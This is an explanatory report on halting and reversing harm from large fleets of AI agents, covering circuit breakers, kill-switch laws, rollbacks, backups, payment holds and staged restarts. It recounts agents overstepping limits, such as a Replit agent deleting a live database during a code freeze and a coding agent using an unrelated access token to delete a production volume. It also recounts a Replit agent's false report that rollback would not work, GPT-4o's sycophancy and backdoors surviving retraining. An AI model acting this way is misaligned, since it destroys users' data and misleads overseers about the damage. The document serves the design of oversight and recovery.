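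But going through the steps takes time. If the breaker spent a minute at each step and the mild measures did not work, the example fleet would perform 45,000 actions before each escalation. A very sharp signal should therefore trigger the pause immediately. Someone also has to decide beforehand which activity is essential, and most operators will say that their own activity is. The proposal is untested, and its authors acknowledge that many of its measures still need development.

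### A rule, a person, or a pause followed by a person

One argument for an automatic halt is speed. In the earlier example, all 15,000 active copies finish doing harm within 20 seconds, so an order from a person would come too late. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some automated safety systems may need the authority to stop agents for this reason, and OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic rule also spares an employee from having to cut off thousands of customers on a suspicion. People can debate the rule beforehand, when nothing is urgent.

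A person can use information that an automatic breaker does not measure. Someone who knows that an urgent software fix came out this morning can dismiss a hundred flags in a minute. A person can also judge who would suffer from the halt, phone a hospital before cutting it off, and explain the decision afterwards. Human orders are therefore better when the harm builds up over hours, the stop itself is dangerous, or the stop has to last for days.

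An automatic pause that people then review combines the two. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close to this, but the agents keep running during the review unless staff act sooner. The example fleet would perform 1.35 million actions in that half hour. Pausing the agents during the review would cut that number to almost nothing, and a false alarm would lose half an hour's work. With the invented prices above, the pause would be worthwhile if about 1 alarm in 230 was real.

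The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill on companion chatbots, used the same design for a different danger. According to Perez, it would have required the operator to stop the chatbot's replies once a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours. The replies could resume only after a human moderator reviewed the case.

It is hard to say what should happen if nobody has made a decision by the time the pause ends. If the agents restart automatically, the pause only delays an overnight failure by half an hour. If they stay paused, one reviewer who doesn't answer the phone can turn a brief interruption into a long outage. The provider could instead restart 1 per cent of the agents and watch them. In the example, that would mean 150 faulty copies and 450 harmful actions in the first minute, which only some businesses could tolerate.

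For work that can wait half an hour, such as purchasing, an automatic pause followed by human review seems the best of the three options, because it responds quickly and its mistakes do fairly little harm. For services where a pause could endanger people, the automatic response should probably only slow or restrict the agents, unless a backup is ready to take over.

It is less clear which organisation the person should work for. The model's provider sees the most but loses money and reputation when it halts its own product. An operator sees only its own agents. A government can order a reluctant company to stop but usually does not see the traffic. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it dangerously unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified.

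### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of past incidents also gives some idea of who has stopped harmful systems in practice. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harm, and set aside 80 to develop his categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified the other 1,400 using the same fixed instructions. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had written beforehand, and personally decided the disputed cases involving agentic systems or physical harm. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

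In 241 of these, somebody or something interrupted the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

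Institutions made 87 per cent of the stops, and automatic cut-offs made the rest. This does not mean that institutions are better at stopping incidents, because most of the incidents involved harms such as deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions, many of which continue long enough for a company or court to respond.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found 340 in which someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the study provides very little evidence about fleets like the ones discussed here.

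The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them, so two models can make the same mistake. He also counted deepfakes and similar material as lacking legal authority, because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Reliable screening of such material is not technically feasible either, so a reader who gives that more weight would count many of these cases as technical gaps, which would lower the figure of 506.

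The database contains only reported incidents. If a company stops a faulty system within seconds and nobody gets hurt, it has little reason to tell anyone, so the true share of failures stopped is probably higher than 20 per cent.

### Laws and bills on stopping

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern systems that are already running. The table adds three US bills.

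| Law or bill | Who could order or carry out a stop | Condition | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system | their own judgement | adopted in 2024; start postponed |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | the head of any central government agency | imminent harm to life or body | provision dates from 2020 |
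| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | developers, providers and state agencies | a serious incident | in force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | the developer, or the secretary of homeland security by order | a defined incident, for the government order | in a House subcommittee in early October 2026 |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | the developer | loss of control | blocked from a fast vote on 16 September 2026 |
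| US Frontier Act | the secretary of commerce, over a company's AI development | imminent catastrophic risk | introduced in July 2026 |

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority is allowed to press the button. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Under a separate provision, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

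The Korean law lets every central agency order an emergency shutdown, which Perez thinks spreads the power too widely to work in a real emergency. Under the same law, the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws he examined.

The most detailed US proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the secretary of homeland security could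 order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not get its own shutdown button or direct access to developers' servers.

The definition of an incident includes interference with a shutdown, the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The pump-seal case might not qualify. If 4,000 firms each lost a $5,000 deposit, the damage would be $20 million, and the agents, though performing badly, would still have been pursuing their intended goal of buying parts. The definition also excludes events in structured testing, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers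 the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

Critics doubt that the government could use such a power well. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports the views of Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He considered it very unlikely that officials could use the law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and more likely that they would use it wrongly. He also feared that companies would do no more than the legal minimum, "a sort of false baseline of safety". The article also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

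Thierer's point about speed is harder to answer, because the secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. That would take too long for a fleet that does its harm within seconds. The power would be more useful for halting a company that refused to stop, or for keeping a model offline after an automatic pause. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

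Under Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the developer would decide whether to order a halt. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists further bills, including one that would have the US standards agency write guidelines on how organisations can track their AI agents and verify who built them.

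Neither Article 14 nor the draft AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum time for stopping a system. The draft applies the phrase "as soon as practicable" to saving the model's weights and records, notifying users and confirming that the company has carried out the order, not to the stop itself. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million for each day of the violation. A day is a long time here, because the example fleet could perform almost 65 million actions in one.

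Existing legal deadlines for related duties are days long. California gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output. A 2025 federal law gives online platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images published without consent. People can meet these deadlines, but a limit of a few seconds would in practice require an automatic pause, and lawmakers would then have to decide how many false halts to accept.

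## What can be undone after the agents have stopped?

After the agents stop, a company can go back to an earlier model, restore data from a backup or a log of changes, and try to reverse what the agents did outside its own systems. It can usually do the first two alone, but the third depends on other people.

Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what agents have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

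### Returning to an earlier model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff were sure something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days.

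Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault. A hidden flaw may be much older than the latest update. Developers often make several versions by further training the same base model, and the backdoors in the Sleeper Agents experiment survived that kind of training. If the purchasing agents' flaw had been in the base model, the previous version might also have ordered a ten-year supply of seals.

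Nobody could have checked for this before the failure, because nobody knew the trigger. Afterwards, engineers could give the pump maker's notice to the older version in a test environment and see what it ordered. They would need to repeat the test many times, because even after 300 correct responses the error rate could be close to 1 per cent, which would mean about 300 of 30,000 instances still placing the order. They should also vary the notice, because the older version might handle the original wording correctly but fail on a slightly different one.

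An older model has other drawbacks. It may lack security improvements, and customers may have written their agents' instructions for the newer one. Its developer may also have retired it and reassigned its servers.

Later cases show that changing the model is not always the right repair. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company traced them to a change in the software and instructions around the model. That change had been live for 16 hours, and the company removed it. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it added a new filter instead of substituting an older model.

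### Snapshots and logs

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment, and a log is a record of every change in order. If a firm takes a snapshot at 02:00 and its agent starts making bad entries at 09:00, restoring the snapshot alone loses seven hours of good work. With a log, engineers can restore the snapshot and then replay the changes made before 09:00. Good entries made after 09:00 are harder to keep, because someone has to separate them from the bad ones and from any that relied on the bad ones.

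Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, typically keeps up to seven days of changes. A user can open a temporary copy of the database as it stood at a chosen time and inspect it without changing the live one. This helps after an agent failure, when people may disagree about when the harm began.

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), he said that the built-in rollback had worked. An agent's account of the damage it did is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to recover.

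Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to its documentation, rolling back an application still does not restore the database unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database requires a separate procedure.

A second case shows how much recovery depends on where the backups are stored. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent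 one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on that volume.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental lots that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had a full backup, but it was three months old, so staff began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

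Abdelwahab, giving Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway then extended the delay to those commands.

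Backups do not always recover everything. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one in July 2026, and that backups recovered only part of the data. Recovery also depends on how the data was deleted. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run a destructive command inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, which was a very different case.

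A backup is safest if the account that can delete the original cannot delete the copy. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian pension fund with $124 billion in assets. Google kept copies in more than one region, but these did not protect the fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a backup with another company saved the data.

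In each of these cases, one organisation lost data. If thousands of companies like PocketOS had needed the same help recovering data on the same afternoon, Railway's staff would have had to choose whom to help first. Restoring 4,000 databases at 20 minutes each would take one team about eight weeks of continuous work, unless it could automate the process.

### When one system goes back and the others do not

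A restored system can contradict other systems that were not restored. Suppose a firm in the pump-seal case restores its order records to 08:59. The ten-year order disappears from its books, but the pump maker still has the order, the deposit and a delivery date. The firm has lost the record showing that it has a deposit to reclaim. Another firm that restores its records might notice that it has no seals on order and buy them again.

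Accountants avoid this problem by never erasing a payment. They record a refund as a second entry, so both sides can see what happened. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to use such actions in a long series of steps, which they called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if the series fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. A purchasing agent that had placed an order, paid a deposit and booked freight would cancel the freight, request the deposit back and then cancel the order.

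Researchers have adapted this idea to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM (2025) writes the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses a group of them if a severity measure shows that they made matters worse. *POLAR* objects that people can check the recovery steps in these systems only after they have run. In a fleet, compensating actions written by the faulty model may also contain the same mistake as the original ones.

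The agent's own records also need checking, because after a restore an agent may still have a note that it has paid a supplier when the payment is no longer in the database. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such notes can become out of date, and that correcting an agent's information does not by itself repair its environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but lets the agent keep a memory of what went wrong so that it can try something else. This works for files and programs inside the restored environment, but not for the pump maker's bank account, which is outside it.

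*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments to count duplicate effects. It ran agents twice on each task, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, from the same random starting point. One run went normally. In the other, the service carried out the action but the confirmation never reached the agent, so the agent could not tell whether to try again.

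The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs in 2,880 such pairs. When they could do the task normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3 per cent of their trials, for example by charging a customer twice.

An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, which lets the service recognise the repeat and ignore it. With these keys, recovery rose from 65 to 100 per cent for wire transfers and from 40 to 100 per cent for subscription renewals. Only three of the twelve services used the keys, so recovery across all tasks rose by just 11 percentage points or so, a difference that could be due to chance. The main study used two small open-weight models, but commercial models showed a similar gap between normal work and recovery.

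The experiment did not test whether agents could reverse a harmful action, but it is directly relevant to halts because an agent whose connection is cut stops receiving confirmations. If each confirmation takes two seconds and the fleet performs 750 actions a second, about 1,500 actions are unconfirmed at any moment. When the agents restart, they may repeat many of these actions unless something first checks with each service which ones went through.

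### Cancelling trades after the fact

Stock markets have a procedure for reversing outside effects on a large scale. After the close on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA agreed to cancel trades priced 60 per cent or more away from the security's 2:40 p.m. level. The rules let an exchange cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one with an obvious error in a term such as its price. The exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold that evening, as the rules did not contain it.

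A fixed limit for cancelling sales produced arbitrary results. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15.60, a fall of 61 per cent, had the sale cancelled, but someone who sold it for $16.40, a fall of 59 per cent, bore the full loss of $23.60 a share.

Some buyers lost as well. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $10 and sold them a minute later at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so he would have sold 1,000 shares he no longer owned. If he had to buy them at $39.50, his profit of $20,000 would turn into a loss of $9,500. He would also have been one of the few willing to buy when the market needed buyers. Traders told the SEC and CFTC staff that the process for canceling trades had not been transparent. The staff concluded that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make people less willing to trade in a crisis.

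In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. If an event involved more than 20 stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. For five to 20 stocks, the threshold was 10 per cent.

When Knight Capital's faulty router traded 154 stocks in 2012, these limits meant that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, where the price had moved by 30 per cent or more. Knight had not intended the other trades either, but their prices were acceptable under the rules. Cancelling them would have passed Knight's loss to the people on the other side, who had done nothing wrong. Knight instead sold most of the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

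Purchases by AI agents usually have no equivalent of an exchange, which sees both sides of a trade and can cancel it for both at once. The 4,000 pump buyers would each have to negotiate with the pump maker, the hauliers and the storage firms. Businesses could write a similar rule into their contracts, for example that either side may cancel within a day any automated order more than ten times the size of the buyer's usual order. Like the market's limits, such a rule would not require proof of what the agent had intended, and it would catch only errors large enough to exceed the contract's threshold.

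### Which actions can be reversed?

Sah and colleagues divide actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An action can move from one class to another over time. For example, Gulf News says a business may be able to stop a payment while it is pending but not once it has gone through.

| Action | Usual remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | delete it | nothing, if nobody has used it |
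| Editing a database | restore the old value or add a correcting entry | decisions made from the wrong value |
| Making a payment | cancel it while pending, or ask for a refund | fees, delay, or a recipient who refuses |
| Publishing a secret | replace the password or key | copies of whatever it gave access to |
| Acting in the physical world | return, repair or pay compensation | used materials, lost time, injury |

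An organisation can disable a leaked password even though it cannot make it secret again. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway's systems and obtained and decrypted stored customer settings, which can include passwords, from at most about 100,000 workspaces, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. Railway replaced its internal credentials and cancelled every user's session and access token. Customers then had to replace their own credentials for other services. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warned users of one database service that issuing a new password did not disable the old one. Medical records and customer lists cannot be replaced as passwords can, so a fleet of agents that leaks them causes permanent harm in a single step.

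Physical effects often begin as ordinary orders. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the vending-machine agent described earlier also ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A shop can cancel an order for fish before dispatch, but after that someone has to look after them.

### A ten-minute hold

One way to keep an action reversible is to delay it. For example, an agent submits a payment, and a separate system holds it for ten minutes before sending it. During that time, a person or a tripped circuit breaker can cancel all the held payments.

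If the hold lasts h seconds and the halt comes T seconds after the first harmful action, the number of actions that have taken effect is

p × N × r × (T − h), or zero if T is less than h

In the earlier example, the fleet performs 750 harmful actions a second. If each action is held for ten minutes and the fleet is halted after five, none of the 225,000 actions takes effect. If the halt comes after 25 minutes, 675,000 take effect, compared with 1,125,000 without the hold. When each agent can do its harm only once, the result is almost all or nothing. All 15,000 harmful actions enter the queue within 20 seconds, so a halt after nine minutes prevents all of them, but one after eleven minutes is too late to prevent any.

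The hold costs money when an agent has nothing else to do while it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 30,000 agents takes one irreversible action an hour and sits idle during one hold in ten. An idle agent costs $20 an hour, as before, so each ten-minute idle wait costs about $3.33. At 3,000 such waits an hour, the total is $10,000 an hour, or about $88 million a year. Preventing 15,000 losses of $5,000 each would save $75 million, so the hold would have to prevent losses on that scale more than once a year to pay for itself.

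Holding only the largest 5 per cent of payments is more sensible. If the waits fall in proportion, the cost drops to about $4.4 million a year, and one prevented failure every 17 years would justify it. But this works only if the harmful payments are among the large ones, so it would not catch a flaw that made every agent overpay by $50.

The length of a hold matters as much as its cost. In the pump-seal case, nobody noticed a problem for the first 50 minutes, so a ten-minute hold without an automatic breaker would have achieved nothing. A four-hour hold would have kept the first orders in the queue until 13:00, half an hour after the stop order reached every instance, and would still have met the 17:00 deadline.

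Long holds work especially well for deletions, because storing unwanted data for two days costs little. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, though it is unclear which deletions this covers. According to a reply in Subham's support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, deletions sent by software took effect immediately and permanently. That reply may predate the change that followed the PocketOS case, so customers may want to test the delay on something unimportant.

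When a service holds an action, it should notify the agent that it has accepted the request and will carry it out later. Otherwise the agent may treat the request as failed and send it again. The agent should also not be able to release its own actions early, since a faulty agent might treat the delay as an obstacle to its task.

### Caps, staged releases and a second model

A cap on irreversible actions limits the damage that nobody can undo. If each agent may make at most $500 of final payments a day, 15,000 faulty copies can lose at most $7.5 million a day. A cap for the whole fleet can be much tighter, if someone sees enough of the payments to enforce it. With a fleet cap of $1 million every ten minutes, a halt within ten minutes would limit the loss to $1 million, however many copies failed. But one busy customer could use up the fleet's allowance and block everyone else.

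A staged release can let a dormant flaw through unless the trial is very long. Suppose the flaw's trigger occurs on one day in a hundred. A week's trial has about a 7 per cent chance of including it, and running 3,000 instances instead of 300 hardly helps, because they all meet the trigger on the same day. The trial would have to last about 300 days for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger. Developers are unlikely to wait that long, so a staged release should leave the previous version running somewhere even after the trial ends.

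Running two different models limits the size of a failure. If each serves half of a fleet of 30,000, a flaw in one can affect at most 15,000 instances. But either model could have a flaw, so failures may come twice as often at half the size, leaving the average damage unchanged. Using two models is still worthwhile where a complete stop would be much worse than two partial ones, as in a hospital.

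A second model also provides somewhere to move the work, but only if it has enough spare capacity. When half of the agents stop, moving all their tasks to the other half doubles its load. A similar shift in load spread Microsoft's failure in November 2026. Since models from different suppliers share some mistakes, engineers should test the second model on whatever triggered the failure before sending it the work.

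### What to check before restarting

In the pump-seal case, the notice would still be in 4,000 inboxes. So before restarting the agents, engineers need to fix the flaw or remove the trigger from mail, memory and shared databases, then test some agents on the real notice with their payment tools disconnected.

The next step is to check for unfinished work. Gulf News advises businesses to look for incomplete transactions and scheduled jobs that are still active. It also advises them to agree before an incident on who may approve a restart. For each action without a confirmation, staff should ask the service that received it what happened, because the experiments with lost confirmations showed that the agents' own records are not enough. Staff must also replace any leaked credentials before the restart.

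Railway's experience in October 2026 shows how easily a company can restart too soon. Its engineers halted customers' builds, the process that turns code into running software, at 17:03 UTC on 20 October. They replaced the stolen credential, checked their repair and, believing they had contained the attack, turned builds back on. They did not know that the attacker had already copied much of Railway's source code, which made it easier to find another way in. Cooper and colleagues report that the company halted builds again at 07:22 the next morning and did not restore them for everyone until late on 22 October. A faulty agent doesn't normally look for new routes as an intruder does, but in both cases a repair can remove one cause and leave another.

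Even a correct repair can lead to a second failure if everything restarts together, as happened in Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May Google had added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within their limits. The release went out region by region, but the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release.

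At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region. Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The feature had a "red button" that could turn it off, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes.

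Smaller regions then recovered, but some larger ones did not, because the many copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once as they restarted and overloaded it. Google had not built in a random delay between attempts. Its engineers had to limit how fast the copies started and direct some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

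The missing feature, randomised exponential backoff, makes each copy wait a random time after a failed attempt and doubles the range of waits after every further failure. In the earlier example, 30,000 agents restart and the lease server answers 1,000 requests a second. If the first range is one second, five doublings widen it to 32 seconds and cut the load to about 940 requests a second, which the server can handle.

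Backoff protects the servers but doesn't reveal a flaw that the repair missed. To catch such a flaw, the operator can restart 1 per cent of the agents first, then 10 per cent, then the rest. The people watching need tools that don't depend on the system they are restarting. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.
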